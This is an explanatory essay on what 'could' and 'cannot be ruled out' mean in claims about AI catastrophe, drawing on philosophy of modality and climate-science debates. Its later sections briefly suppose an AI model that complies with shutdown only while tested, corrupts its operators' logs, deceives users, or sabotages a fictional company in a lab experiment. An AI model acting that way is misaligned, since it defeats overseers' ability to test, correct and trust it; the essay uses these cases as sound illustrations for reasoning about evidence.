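# "Could happen" and "cannot be ruled out" in claims about AI risk

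## What kinds of possibility "AI could cause a catastrophe" may assert

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often say that it could cause a catastrophe, up to the extinction of humanity, or that nobody can rule one out. People who think the danger is small use the same vocabulary when they say that AI systems could turn out to be easy to control and that researchers might solve the safety problems in time. Both groups are making modal claims, which are about what could or must be the case rather than what is the case.

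A bare possibility claim is a modal claim with no probability, mechanism or conditions attached, such as "Advanced AI could cause human extinction." The word "could" has at least four meanings here, and the one the speaker intends determines what would show the sentence to be true or false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what someone or something "cannot" do. Four of them are each true, on one reading, for a different sort of reason. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built planes that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence shows his innocence. Saying that something *could* happen denies a "cannot", so "could"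 has the same ambiguity and may express logical, physical, practical or epistemic possibility.

Logicians have a notation for this. Let p stand for any statement, say "advanced AI causes human extinction". Then ◇p means "possibly p", □p means "necessarily p", and ¬ means "not". An equivalence links the two symbols:

¬◇p ↔ □¬p

To say that p is not possible is to say that not-p is necessary. Philosophers often read the symbols in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. ◇p is true when p holds in at least one possible world, and □p is true when p holds in all of them. If p is "AI causes extinction", someone who asserts ◇p needs only one world in which that happens, while someone who replies that AI *cannot* cause extinction asserts □¬p and has to exclude every such world. "AI could be safe" is as easy to support as the warning, since it also requires only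 one world.

### Logical, physical and practical possibility

An event is logically possible if the description of it contains no contradiction. A consistent description establishes this kind of possibility, and anyone who derives a contradiction from the description defeats it. "Engineers build a machine, the machine acts, and afterwards no human being is alive" passes at once. A story about AI fails only in odd cases. Suppose that the machine wins by running a program that correctly determines, for every computer program and every input, whether that program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there can be no such program, so nothing could happen as the story has it, however advanced the machine. Apart from cases like this one, nearly every AI disaster in fiction is logically possible. So is nearly every AI paradise, and neither side gains much by pointing it out. (Many philosophers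 recognise a further kind, metaphysical possibility, which some consistent descriptions lack: a substance with atomic number 78, they hold, simply would not be gold. Little in the debate about AI turns on such cases.)

An event is physically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature. The most direct proof is that it has already happened. If it has never happened, one has to show that the laws allow it, either by calculation or by pointing to an existing system that works in the same way. Showing that the event would break one of these laws refutes the claim that it is possible.

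Hardly anyone disputes that some physical process could kill every human being. The dispute about extinction by AI is over whether a machine could be capable enough to do it against resistance. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, gives the usual argument that it could: no law of physics requires machine minds to stay weaker than biological ones, and aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets also seemed unattainable before people built them. Human brains support this argument because they are physical systems, so thinking itself breaks no physical law. The historical examples are weaker support than they seem, because they are all successes, and physics also allows things that nobody has managed to build. "No known law excludes it" is also a slightly weaker claim than "it is compatible with the laws", because nobody claims to know all the laws.

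An event is practically possible if people or machines can bring it about from present circumstances, with means that exist or that someone can develop. Travelling from London to New York in an hour is physically possible, since astronauts on the International Space Station cover that distance in less than a quarter of an hour, but it is not practically possible for a traveller who sets out today. *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges* (Mandelkern, 2024) makes the general point that possibility is relative to the world one starts from, so rain on earth may be possible from a world like ours and impossible from another. Practical possibility is by definition relative to present circumstances, and is close to what the philosopher Paul Teller calls "actual possibility", which *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) explains as a state of the world that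 events up to a given time have not ruled out.

To establish a practical possibility, one lays out a route and shows, for each step, that some available or foreseeable means would accomplish it. In the AI case, the route has to run from today's companies and computers to a system of the required capability, and from that system to the death of everyone, including people on remote islands and people who fight back. A critic can defeat the claim by finding a step that no such means could accomplish, or by showing that the steps do not combine. It is easy to forget that two things can each be possible without being possible together (◇p and ◇q do not entail ◇(p ∧ q)). A coin can land heads and can land tails, but it cannot do both in one toss. Similarly, an AI system might be able to hide from its operators and might be able to acquire factories, but arguing for each step separately does not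 show that it could acquire factories while hiding.

The words "or that someone can develop" set no time limit on practical possibility. Without one, a technology that engineers might have in five hundred years counts as much as one they might have next spring, and the claim becomes closer to one about physical possibility. A speaker who means practical possibility should therefore give a time horizon. So should a speaker who says "AI systems cannot do that", since this may be true only of this year's systems.

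These three kinds nest. Begin with all the worlds that one can describe without contradiction. Keep the worlds that obey the actual laws of nature, and of those keep the ones that people or machines can reach from present circumstances. Knuuttila and colleagues describe the possibilities that scientists study in much the same way, with logical possibility as the most general space and with laws, or the history of a system, narrowing it. Hence:

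practically possible → physically possible → logically possible

These implications hold in only one direction. If a laboratory carries out one step of a feared scenario, that step is possible in all three senses. If a physicist shows that a step would break a law of nature, it is also practically impossible, and there is no need to examine the engineering. But the physical possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, does not show that anyone can build it, let alone soon. Similarly, if an engineer finds that no present method leads to superintelligence, that does not show that physics excludes it.

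### Epistemic possibility

Fred's innocence, in the list of "cannots", is a matter of evidence. An event is epistemically possible for a person or group if what they know does not exclude it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* contrasts a way the world could have been with a way it might yet turn out to be, given some body of information. On this reading, "advanced AI could cause human extinction" means "for all we know, advanced AI will cause human extinction". One can establish this claim by showing that nothing the group knows excludes extinction, and refute it by showing that something the group knows does. Philosophers disagree about whose information counts and what it takes to exclude something, but on the standard view the claim always depends on somebody's information.

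The same words can therefore be true from one person and false from another. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, a woman who does not know her grandmother's itinerary can truly say that perhaps her grandmother is in Venezuela, but her cousin, who has just learned that the trip was cancelled, cannot. Practical possibility also changes over time, but it changes with circumstances, not with knowledge as such. If a prisoner in a palace has not noticed that the guards have locked every door, "I might get out tonight" is true for him on the epistemic reading, although getting out is practically impossible.

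Epistemic possibility therefore has no fixed place among the nested kinds. It cuts across them, and two examples show this from opposite directions.

Something can be epistemically possible, meaning that it may be true for all anyone knows, and still be logically or physically impossible. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even whole number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 7 and 13. Nobody has proved or disproved it, so its truth and its falsity are both epistemically possible. But on the common view mathematical truths are necessary, so one of the two is logically impossible (counting mathematics as part of logic). Similarly, an undiscovered limit on computation might make it physically impossible for an AI system to improve itself very fast. Researchers who did not know of the limit would still speak truly, on the epistemic reading, if they said that such fast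 improvement could happen.

Suppose a woman is in Paris and her friends know it. She could have been in Rome, since her being there involves no contradiction, no law of nature prevented it, and there were flights she could have taken yesterday. But "She might be in Rome" is false when her friends say it, because they know where she is. The same sentence can be true when said by a colleague who doesn't know. Similarly, whatever the AI systems of 2023 could have done, nobody today can truly say that they might have wiped out humanity that year, because we know they didn't.

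In English, "might" tends to signal epistemic possibility and "could have" one of the other kinds, while plain "could" is used for all of them. A speaker may defend the claim that AI could cause extinction in its epistemic sense, by pointing out how little anyone knows about future AI, and leave listeners with the impression that the speaker has found a practical route to extinction. The philosopher John Norton thinks science should disregard possibility derived from ignorance. In a passage that Knuuttila and colleagues quote, he objects that those who rely on it "allow the assertion of possibilities where prudence would dictate silence". He has a point, since the less a group knows about a subject, the more possibilities it will be unable to rule out. But his objection is to the value of such claims as findings about the world. They can still be true, and a list of what remains open is still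 useful to people who must decide before the evidence is in.

### Possibility and probability

A possibility claim of any kind does not specify a probability. "Possibly p" (◇p) is consistent with p having a probability of 99 per cent or one in a billion. In some mathematical settings, p can even be possible with a probability of zero. For example, a dart lands on some exact point of the board, although the probability of its landing on that point was zero.

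The claims that something could happen (◇p) and that it could fail to happen (◇¬p) can both be true, and in disputes about the future they usually are. For example, advanced AI could cause human extinction, and it could fail to. Someone who answers a warning with "but it could also go well" has therefore not contradicted it. Probabilities are different because P(p) + P(¬p) = 1, so anyone who argues that p is more probable is also arguing that ¬p is less probable.

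The word "could" leaves the probability of a catastrophe open, and expert estimates of it vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who takes it to be effectively zero. Both could accept the sentence "advanced AI could cause human extinction" if LeCun read it as a claim about logical possibility, or about a physical possibility too remote to matter.

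Field also surveyed 111 AI experts. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements, since the shares add up to 120 per cent. The two views are compatible, because one can think a risk deserves researchers' concern and still think that others exaggerate it. Agreement that a danger deserves concern therefore shows little about how likely people think it is. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to responded, so the percentages can't be taken as the opinion of the field.

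### "Can" as a word for ability

Claims about AI systems also often use "can" to express ability, as in "this model can find security flaws". Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility*, contrasts this use with the "can" in "hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if the local climate, soil and other relevant facts are compatible with hydrangeas growing. He gives the example of Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination. The facts are compatible with her happening to dial the right numbers, but most people would still hesitate to say that she can open the safe.

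The rule that whatever happens is possible also fails for ability. Nadathur, in a talk on the logic of ability, describes Tara, a beginner at golf who misses most of her shots but once makes a hole in one. A hole in one was evidently possible, but it is much less clear that Tara *can* make one, because she cannot do it reliably.

Some machine-learning researchers count a model as capable of a task only if it performs the task reliably. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability only if its average score, over many questions and many phrasings of the prompt, stays significantly above a baseline and is robust to small changes of wording. The same paper distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of solving them. Success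 is effectively impossible below a very small threshold ε, and the model solves the task dependably above a threshold δ, so "lucky guesses" do not count. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single failed test item does not show that a capability is missing, because the question may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer.

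Where the worry is catastrophe, however, reliability may be the wrong thing to ask for. If one success does the damage, and the system or its user can keep trying, luck is enough. When each independent attempt succeeds with probability s, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts would not count as capable of it by any ordinary standard. Yet over a thousand attempts, it has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. "The model cannot do this", meaning that it lacks the ability, is therefore compatible with "this could happen". Conversely, a model that can do something reliably may never do it.

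### Three well-known statements

Public warnings about AI differ considerably in modal strength. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement, quoted in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

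The statement's main verb is "should", so the signatories were making a recommendation, and the word "risk" expresses the possibility. Speaking of a risk of extinction from AI assumes that such an extinction is possible in some sense that matters for policy, presumably a practical or an epistemic one. The signatories did not say how probable it is. The mention of nuclear war doesn't imply a probability either, because a danger may deserve priority for its size or its neglect as well as its likelihood. The press release's headline was stronger, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". It compared the risks themselves, whereas the signatories had endorsed only the sentence about priorities. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was more guarded in the same release, referring to "the risk that future AIs could pose a threat to human existence", where "risk", "could"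 and "threat" each weaken the claim a little further.

Two months earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written in *Time* magazine that the "most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like present circumstances, "is that literally everyone on Earth will die". He explicitly rejected a weaker reading. In a passage that BusinessWorld quoted in *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), he wrote that he did not mean "maybe possibly some remote chance" but "the obvious thing that would happen". He was making a conditional claim, that this outcome is highly probable if somebody builds such a system under present conditions.

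The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says without a "could" that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. The book's full claim, which Lawfare quotes, has a narrower condition. It says that if someone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Read literally, this leaves no room for exceptions. But in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they do not mean the title to convey "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when it is "technically possible" that a brilliant doctor will save him. They are thus asserting that the probability of everyone's death, given that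 someone builds superintelligence, is very high. A reader could accept this and still think extinction unlikely, if he expected governments to prevent anyone from building it.

Not everyone who warns about AI argues from bare possibility. Yudkowsky took care to claim more than that extinction is possible, so a critic who replies that it is merely possible misses his claim and would do better to argue that survival is more likely. On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares call survival technically possible, but they do not think this justifies taking the risk. Since they ask optimists for more than a bare possibility, they cannot answer "nobody can rule it out" when someone asks for the evidence behind "everyone dies".

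## What it means that something cannot be ruled out

Someone who says of an AI catastrophe that "nobody can rule it out" claims that it is epistemically possible. Whether this is true depends on what it takes for knowledge to exclude an event, and on whether a possibility needs some support beyond not having been refuted. Philosophers have given incompatible answers. Some of these answers imply that almost anyone who has not studied the question can truly say that AI could kill everyone, while others require a good deal of research before a person is entitled to say it.

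### The rival analyses

*Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2023) divides most of these answers into ignorance views and strong possibility views. On an ignorance view, to call something possible is to express a lack of knowledge. In the simplest version, which Katzav attributes to John Hawthorne, p is possible if and only if nobody knows that p is false. In G. E. Moore's version, p is possible if and only if it is not certain that p is false. People know many things without being certain of them, so Moore's version counts more things as possible. In Jason Stanley's version, p is possible if and only if nothing known *obviously* entails that p is false, so an entailment that everyone has overlooked does not make p impossible.

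Ian Hacking (1967) thought that a speaker could be wrong about what is possible even when nobody knew better. In his example, the mate of a salvage ship miscalculates from an old log and says that a wreck may be in a certain bay. No one knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log shows that the wrecked ship went down at least thirty miles away. Hacking concludes that the mate was mistaken and the wreck could not have been in the bay. He therefore held that something is possible only if nobody knows it to be false and no practicable investigation would show it to be false. Keith DeRose (1991) held that context determines whose knowledge counts and which ways of finding out are relevant. Suppose that doctors have tested a man for cancer and that a negative result would exclude it. A friend who has not heard the result can sensibly say "I don't know whether it's possible that he has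 cancer". On the simplest view this would be an odd thing to say, since it is possible that he has cancer if nobody knows that he is free of it.

On a strong possibility view, p also needs some support from the evidence, though not much. Dougherty and Rysiew require p to have a non-negligible probability on the total evidence, which they take it to have unless the evidence recognisably entails that p is false. Przyjemski requires evidence for p, however weak, that no other evidence defeats. Similarly, Norton holds in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* that the possible is what our evidence positively allows.

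Two further proposals come from the philosophy of climate science. In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) counts p as possible if and only if it is logically consistent with everything we know. Showing that p is possible then requires checking it against all of that knowledge, so the standard is harder to meet than it sounds. On Katzav's own analysis, p is possible exactly when nobody knows it to be false and it does not conflict with roughly accurate knowledge of "the basic way things are" in its domain, meaning the circumstances there and the laws or mechanisms at work. To establish this, one has to show how something like those mechanisms could bring p about, but one does not have to check p against everything else we know.

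The table shows how far these analyses diverge on the claim that before 2040 an AI system outside its operators' control will cut off the electricity supply of a whole continent. It gives their verdicts for three imaginary states of knowledge. In the first, there is no evidence either way and no feasible study would settle the matter. In the second, engineers know several facts about power grids that together exclude such a blackout, but nobody has done the month's work needed to put them together. In the third, researchers have good but simplified models of grids and AI systems that show how the blackout could happen, but nobody has checked these models against the many other relevant things that are known. "No" means that the blackout does not count as epistemically possible on that analysis, which is a weaker claim than saying it cannot happen.

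| What "possible" requires | No evidence either way | Known facts exclude it, but nobody has combined them | Good models show a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows it to be false | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody knows it to be false, and practicable investigation would not show it to be false | Yes | No | Undecided until someone investigates |
| The total evidence gives it some support | No | No | Yes, unless the unchecked evidence defeats the models |
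| It is consistent with everything known | Undecided until someone checks | No | Undecided until someone checks the rest |
| Nobody knows it to be false, and it is consistent with approximate knowledge of how grids and AI systems work | No | No | Yes |

(On Dougherty and Rysiew's generous standard for support, the "No" in the first column would become a "Yes", because nothing in the evidence entails that the blackout will not happen.)

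A speaker who has only the first row in mind can say "AI could black out a continent" in all three situations, but a listener thinking of the last row will take it to mean that somebody has worked out how to do it.

### Possibility from ignorance

On the simplest ignorance view, a speaker's ignorance alone makes a catastrophe "possible". Let K be the set of statements that someone knows, let Poss(K) be the set of statements consistent with K, and assume for simplicity that people notice every consequence of what they know. If a better-informed person knows all of K and more besides, so that K ⊆ K′, then

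Poss(K′) ⊆ Poss(K)

If one person knows everything another knows and more, he can rule out at least as many possibilities, and usually more. Someone who knew nothing would have to count every consistent statement as possible. Knowing less therefore usually leaves a person with more AI disasters that he cannot rule out, and more good outcomes too, so the number of disasters he cannot rule out is a poor measure of the danger.

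In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), Katzav illustrates the problem with a six-year-old who wonders whether the child next door has hacked his offline Minecraft world. The boy imagines that the neighbour improves the graphics while the family sleeps and the computer is off, and that everything reverts to normal when anyone looks. Nothing he knows about hacking rules this out. Katzav argues that if people must take epistemic possibilities seriously, the ignorance view gives them too many to reason about, including many that correspond to nothing the world has the potential to do.

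A defender of the ignorance view can deny that people must take every epistemic possibility seriously. Possibilities are easy to come by, the defender might say, so we need a further test to pick out those that deserve attention. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster, 2021) reports that writers on the precautionary principle already apply such a test, since they all agree that only a realistic possibility of harm warrants precaution. This position is consistent, but it creates a problem for anyone who warns or reassures. If "nobody can rule it out" is also true of the hacked Minecraft world, the sentence does not show that an AI catastrophe deserves more attention than the hacking does.

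It is also one thing not to know that a catastrophe won't happen, and another to know that it might. Beddor and Goldstein, in *Mighty Knowledge*, examine the theory that these are the same, so that someone knows that p might be true exactly when p is compatible with what he knows. With K now standing for "he knows that", the theory is

K◇p ↔ ¬K¬p

The theory has the strange consequence that if p is true, everybody knows that p might be true, because nobody can know that a truth is false. If AI will in fact black out a continent in 2039, then people who have never heard of AI already know that it might. Beddor and Goldstein also give the example of Joey, who has failed an exam but has not seen the results. Passing is compatible with everything he knows, yet his examiners would not say that he knows he might have passed. They conclude that knowing that something might be so, like other knowledge,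 requires a belief that could not easily have been false. Someone who says "we *know* that AI could do this" therefore needs grounds beyond his own lack of contrary information.

Beddor and Goldstein also report a reason to doubt the older account, on which "might" describes the speaker's information. Someone who says that a train might arrive by five will take it back on learning of a delay, even though her earlier information did leave an arrival by five open. Some theorists infer that people say "it might" to get the audience to give the event a high enough credence (degree of belief). Others think that the older account can explain the retraction. If the newer account is right, a critic who answers "No, it couldn't" is rejecting that credence, and the speaker can't defend himself by saying that he was only reporting what he didn't know.

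### Who has to show what

Researchers who draw up scenarios for policymakers must decide which to include. They can show that some scenarios are consistent with what they know and that others are inconsistent with it, but for most scenarios about a distant or complicated future they have shown neither. Betz describes a dilemma about how to treat these. One rule, which he calls modal inductivism or modal verificationism, counts a scenario as possible only once someone has shown that it is consistent with our knowledge. The other, modal falsificationism, counts it as possible until someone has shown that it is inconsistent.

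Under the verificationist rule, a list of AI futures would contain little beyond modest extensions of what existing systems do. It would omit both an AI takeover and a superintelligence that stays safely under human control, because nobody has shown that either is consistent with everything we know about computers, institutions and human resistance. A reader might then conclude that neither can happen. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, calls this inference the verificationist fallacy. His example is the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which derived its range of future sea levels from climate model simulations alone. The models were known to omit the melting of the polar ice sheets, so the report systematically underestimated the uncertainty.

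The falsificationist rule puts the takeover on the list, together with every other story that nobody has refuted, such as those in which an AI system kills everyone within a week, refuses all work, or settles every war. Inventing such a story takes an afternoon and refuting it may take years, so the list would keep growing as people thought of new ones. Betz's *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009) nevertheless treats this as the sounder rule for policy advice, though it also discusses the rule's limitations. This preference is understandable because a scenario that researchers wrongly leave off the list gets no further thought, while one that they wrongly include can still be removed later.

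Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, avoids the dilemma by asking researchers to report separately which possibilities they have verified, which they have refuted and which remain undecided, instead of describing the future with the single word "possible". Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, warns that these labels are not symmetrical. Verifying a possibility shows only that the hypothesis is consistent with background knowledge, so it may still be false, whereas refuting a possibility shows that the hypothesis is false, given that knowledge.

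In a report on AI, "someone uses an AI system to write fraudulent emails" would go under verified possibilities, since people have done it. A machine that wins by deciding for every program whether it will stop would go under refuted ones, since Turing proved that no machine can do this. Both the takeover and the safely controlled superintelligence would be undecided, and readers could see that the report has not shown that either is possible. Sorting possibilities this way makes decisions harder, as Betz admits, because standard decision rules assume a single list of outcomes. A planner who prepares for the worst case has to decide whether that means the worst verified case or the worst that nobody has refuted.

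It is also hard to verify that something is possible. Betz argues that a simulation shows its result to be possible only if the model and all its inputs are jointly consistent with what we know. Climate models include idealised assumptions known to be false, and he doubts that they can verify possibilities at all. The same reasoning would limit what a staged experiment shows about AI. If an AI model sabotages a fictional company in a laboratory, the experiment shows that the model can behave that way in that set-up. But the set-up is partly false as a description of any real company, so by Betz's standard the experiment alone does not show that sabotage of a real one is possible.

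### Scientists arguing for a possibility

Katzav thinks Betz's standard is too strict and that of the ignorance views too weak, and he supports this with a dispute about Antarctic ice. Floating ice shelves hold back the ice on land behind them. If warming destroys the shelves, it may expose tall cliffs, which may collapse and expose further cliffs, so that the ice sheet retreats faster and faster. In 2016 DeConto and Pollard used a three-dimensional computer model to argue that, partly through this mechanism, Antarctica has the potential to add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100 if emissions continue unabated. They said their figures were not predictions but "possible envelopes of behaviour".

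Before DeConto and Pollard's study, the highest estimate that left out cliff collapse was 0.45 metres. But hardly anyone had examined cliff collapse, and nobody had excluded a contribution of more than a metre. On the simplest ignorance view, where "possible" means "not known to be false", everyone should already have agreed that such a contribution was possible, and DeConto and Pollard had no need to argue for it. Yet they did argue for it, and other scientists attacked the argument. Earlier work had assumed that ice cliffs collapse once they are taller than about 90 metres, a figure derived from cliffs that were already exposed. Clerc and colleagues (2019) modelled what happens when the supporting ice shelf takes days or weeks to disappear, a timescale they estimated from the break-up of the Larsen B shelf. They found that only cliffs taller than about 540 metres would then collapse. On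 the ignorance view, this result would be irrelevant, because DeConto and Pollard would have granted that the timescale was an open question.

Katzav argues that adding Hacking's condition about further investigation does not help much. Nobody expected research in the next few years to refute the claim, and DeConto and Pollard did not try to show that it would survive later research. In a 2020 paper, DeConto, Pollard and their co-authors could "neither confirm nor exclude" cliff collapse as a main driver of Antarctic ice loss.

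Defenders of the ignorance view have two replies. The first is that calling something "possible" requires no argument, but people give arguments to draw attention to a possibility that others should not neglect. Katzav answers that the meaning of "possible" would then play no part in a long scientific debate that the participants describe as being about what is possible. The second reply is that the scientists were really arguing about *how* remote the possibility was. But several of the papers ask whether the mechanism can operate at all, or on the timescale required. Katzav also thinks it unreasonable to assume that the scientists wrote "possible" when they meant "plausible", given how much the difference matters in their field.

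Katzav uses research on ice ages to show that some evidence may still be too little to establish that something could happen. In 1993 Saltzman and colleagues published a model with four variables (such as the mass of the northern ice sheets and the carbon dioxide in the air) in which the cycle of ice ages stops if carbon dioxide stays at recent levels. They presented this as a physically plausible illustration and did not conclude that the real climate might behave the same way. On Katzav's reading, climate scientists accepted that emissions might delay the next ice age only when richer models, which roughly represent the atmosphere, oceans and ice sheets and their interactions, produced the delay. Models of AI progress with two or three equations would seem to provide similarly limited evidence, whether they show AI speeding up AI research until growth explodes or show growth levelling off.

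Katzav makes a convincing case, which he limits to climate science. He calls climate prediction a technical field with its own vocabulary for uncertainty, and he leaves open that "possible" may have a weaker meaning in everyday speech. A developer's technical analysis of how its systems might cause harm is perhaps similar enough to climate science for his standard to apply, but an open letter to the general public probably isn't. His standard is also hard to apply to future AI, because climate models rest on well-tested physics and there is no comparable theory of superintelligent systems. On his analysis, many claims about such systems, both hopeful and fearful, would not count as epistemic possibilities for now, and researchers would need another way to say that they had not ruled them out.

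### Possibilities and upper probabilities

One other way is to give a possibility a degree. In possibility theory, a branch of logic and computing, each statement receives a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible). Writing Π for the degree of possibility, the rule for "A or B" is

Π(A ∪ B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

Degrees of possibility do not add up the way probabilities of mutually exclusive events do. If ten models each show that an event is fully possible, its degree of possibility is still 1. Katzav counts this as an advantage, since models that share assumptions may produce the same result without providing much new evidence. He would reserve the value 1 for what people should take seriously in practice. Lower values would cover what no one has yet shown to be possible, including ideas that deserve research but not action.

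Many writers interpret Π as an upper probability, the highest probability that the evidence permits, so that P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A. "We cannot rule it out" would then mean something like "the evidence allows its probability to be as high as this". Katzav argues against this reading, using a study of sea levels by Le Cozannet and colleagues (2017). The IPCC had judged it at least 66 per cent likely that, with high emissions, seas would rise by 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. Le Cozannet and colleagues gave this range a possibility of 1. They gave values outside it a possibility of at most 0.34, because the IPCC's judgement left a probability of at most 34 per cent for those values.

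The possibilities inherit any mistake in the IPCC's probabilities, even though possibility theory was supposed to make those probabilities unnecessary. Also, if a rise above 0.98 metres may have a probability of 34 per cent, people planning a sea wall cannot ignore it, and it makes little sense to give it a possibility of only 0.34 rather than call it fully possible. The same would be true at 3.4 per cent, because events that rare do happen in the climate system. Finally, an upper probability cannot distinguish an event that is known to be rare from one that may not be possible at all. We can reasonably give a supervolcanic eruption by 2100 a low probability because we know such eruptions are infrequent. We have no such frequency for a large contribution to sea-level rise from collapsing ice cliffs, and the evidence is thin and conflicting.

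A defender of upper probabilities could reply that the ice cliffs should simply get an upper probability close to 1, which is an honest way to represent not knowing. But the six-year-old would have to give the same number to the hacked Minecraft world, so the number does not separate a mechanism that glaciologists are investigating from a fantasy. For AI, the corresponding difference is between "the probability of a takeover is at most 5 per cent" and "nobody has yet shown that a takeover can happen". Someone can hold the second view without having any basis for the first. (Where testers can repeat the same trial many times, they can calculate a statistical upper bound from the results, and much of this objection falls away.)

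Dethier (2023), in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, defends the use of probabilities. One of Dethier's reasons, as Katzav reports it, is that a probability curve fitted to the models' results gives at least some information about extremes, while the advocate of possibilities says nothing about them. Katzav replies that such a curve misleads when the models share a fault. Around 2010, for example, the leading climate models could produce a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates for past collapses. Experts can share faults too. Betz calls it the "guru fallacy" to derive probabilities from expert judgement without any reason to think the experts are proficient on that particular question. Deriving a probability of extinction by AI from experts' widely differing estimates may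 be an instance of this.

### What ruling out requires

Refuting every AI takeover story told so far would not show that a takeover is impossible, because there may be a story that nobody has thought of. Betz makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started, people worried that it might create stable black holes that would swallow the Earth. The safety assessment group argued that there was no consistent physical scenario in which microscopic black holes are stable and absorb matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he points out that physicists may just not have formulated such a scenario yet.

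In practice, people who say they have ruled something out have left some alternatives unexamined. If they had to exclude even the stories that nobody has thought of, they could rule out almost nothing. They could not rule out that tomorrow's breakfast will end civilisation, for example, because someone might still think of a way for it to happen. Whether they have ruled something out therefore depends on which alternatives they are entitled to leave unexamined.

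David Lewis gave an influential answer in "Elusive Knowledge" (1996). He proposed that a person knows that p if and only if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except those we are properly ignoring. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if she would have had different experiences or memories had it been actual. Under Lewis's rules, we may never properly ignore the possibility that is actual, or one to which the person gives, or ought to give, a sufficiently high degree of belief. If we may not ignore one possibility, we also may not ignore another that saliently resembles it. But we may normally assume that a sample is representative and that perception, memory and testimony are working properly.

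A company might test a model a thousand times, find that it always obeys an instruction to shut down, and say that it has ruled out resistance to shutdown in ordinary use. But a model that obeys only when it is being tested would have produced the same results, so the evidence does not eliminate that possibility. On Lewis's account, whether the company knows that the model won't resist then depends on whether it may properly ignore the possibility. Normally it may treat its sample of tests as representative. But if a closely related model had behaved well in tests and badly outside them, the company could not properly ignore the possibility, under Lewis's rule about resemblance. And if the model will in fact resist, nobody may properly ignore that, however reasonable the company's confidence was.

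Lewis also thought that where a mistake would be disastrous, even a low degree of belief in a possibility may be enough to forbid ignoring it. This favours people who warn about AI, but Lewis added that the degree of belief must not be high merely because the possibility is unspecific. "Something goes terribly wrong with AI" is more probable than any particular disaster because it covers all of them, and the extra probability alone does not oblige anyone to consider it.

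The most disputed of Lewis's rules is the rule of attention. If we are attending to a possibility, we are not ignoring it, and so we are not *properly* ignoring it. So anyone can undermine a claim to have ruled something out just by mentioning an alternative that the evidence does not eliminate. A critic can ask the company, "But what if the model has corrupted your logs in a way you can't detect?" without any evidence that it has. Likewise, when researchers say they know that a model tried to deceive its users, someone who thinks AI is safe can ask whether a prankster fabricated the transcripts. Lewis accepted that raising such possibilities destroys knowledge, but he thought it does so only until people go back to ignoring them.

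Many philosophers think this makes knowledge too easy to destroy. In 2009, Michael Blome-Tillmann proposed replacing attention with presupposition, so that people cannot properly ignore a possibility if it is compatible with what they are taking for granted in the conversation. The company's engineers can consider the question about the logs and still take for granted that the logs are genuine, so the question alone does not prevent them from properly ignoring the scenario. Lewis's other rules still apply, however. If the engineers have found signs of tampering that ought to make them suspicious, they have not ruled out corrupted logs, even if no one has mentioned the possibility.

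## Why events cannot refute a bare possibility claim

Suppose someone says in 2026 that an AI system outside its operators' control could black out a whole continent before 2040. If such a blackout happens in 2035, she was right, but if 2040 arrives without one, she can still say she was right, because she claimed only that it could happen. Events therefore cannot refute her claim, nor can they refute the claim that AI could turn out to be easy to control.

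### Proof and refutation

Whatever happens is possible. With p for the blackout,

p → ◇p

A single blackout would therefore prove "possibly p" in the logical, physical and practical senses. Negating both halves of the implication and reversing it gives

¬◇p → ¬p

Fourteen years without a blackout do not show that a blackout is impossible. An impossible event will not happen, but it is invalid to infer that an event was impossible because it did not happen (¬p → ¬◇p). A coin that landed tails could have landed heads. To refute "possibly p", a critic has to establish that p is necessarily false (□¬p), and we can observe only the actual world.

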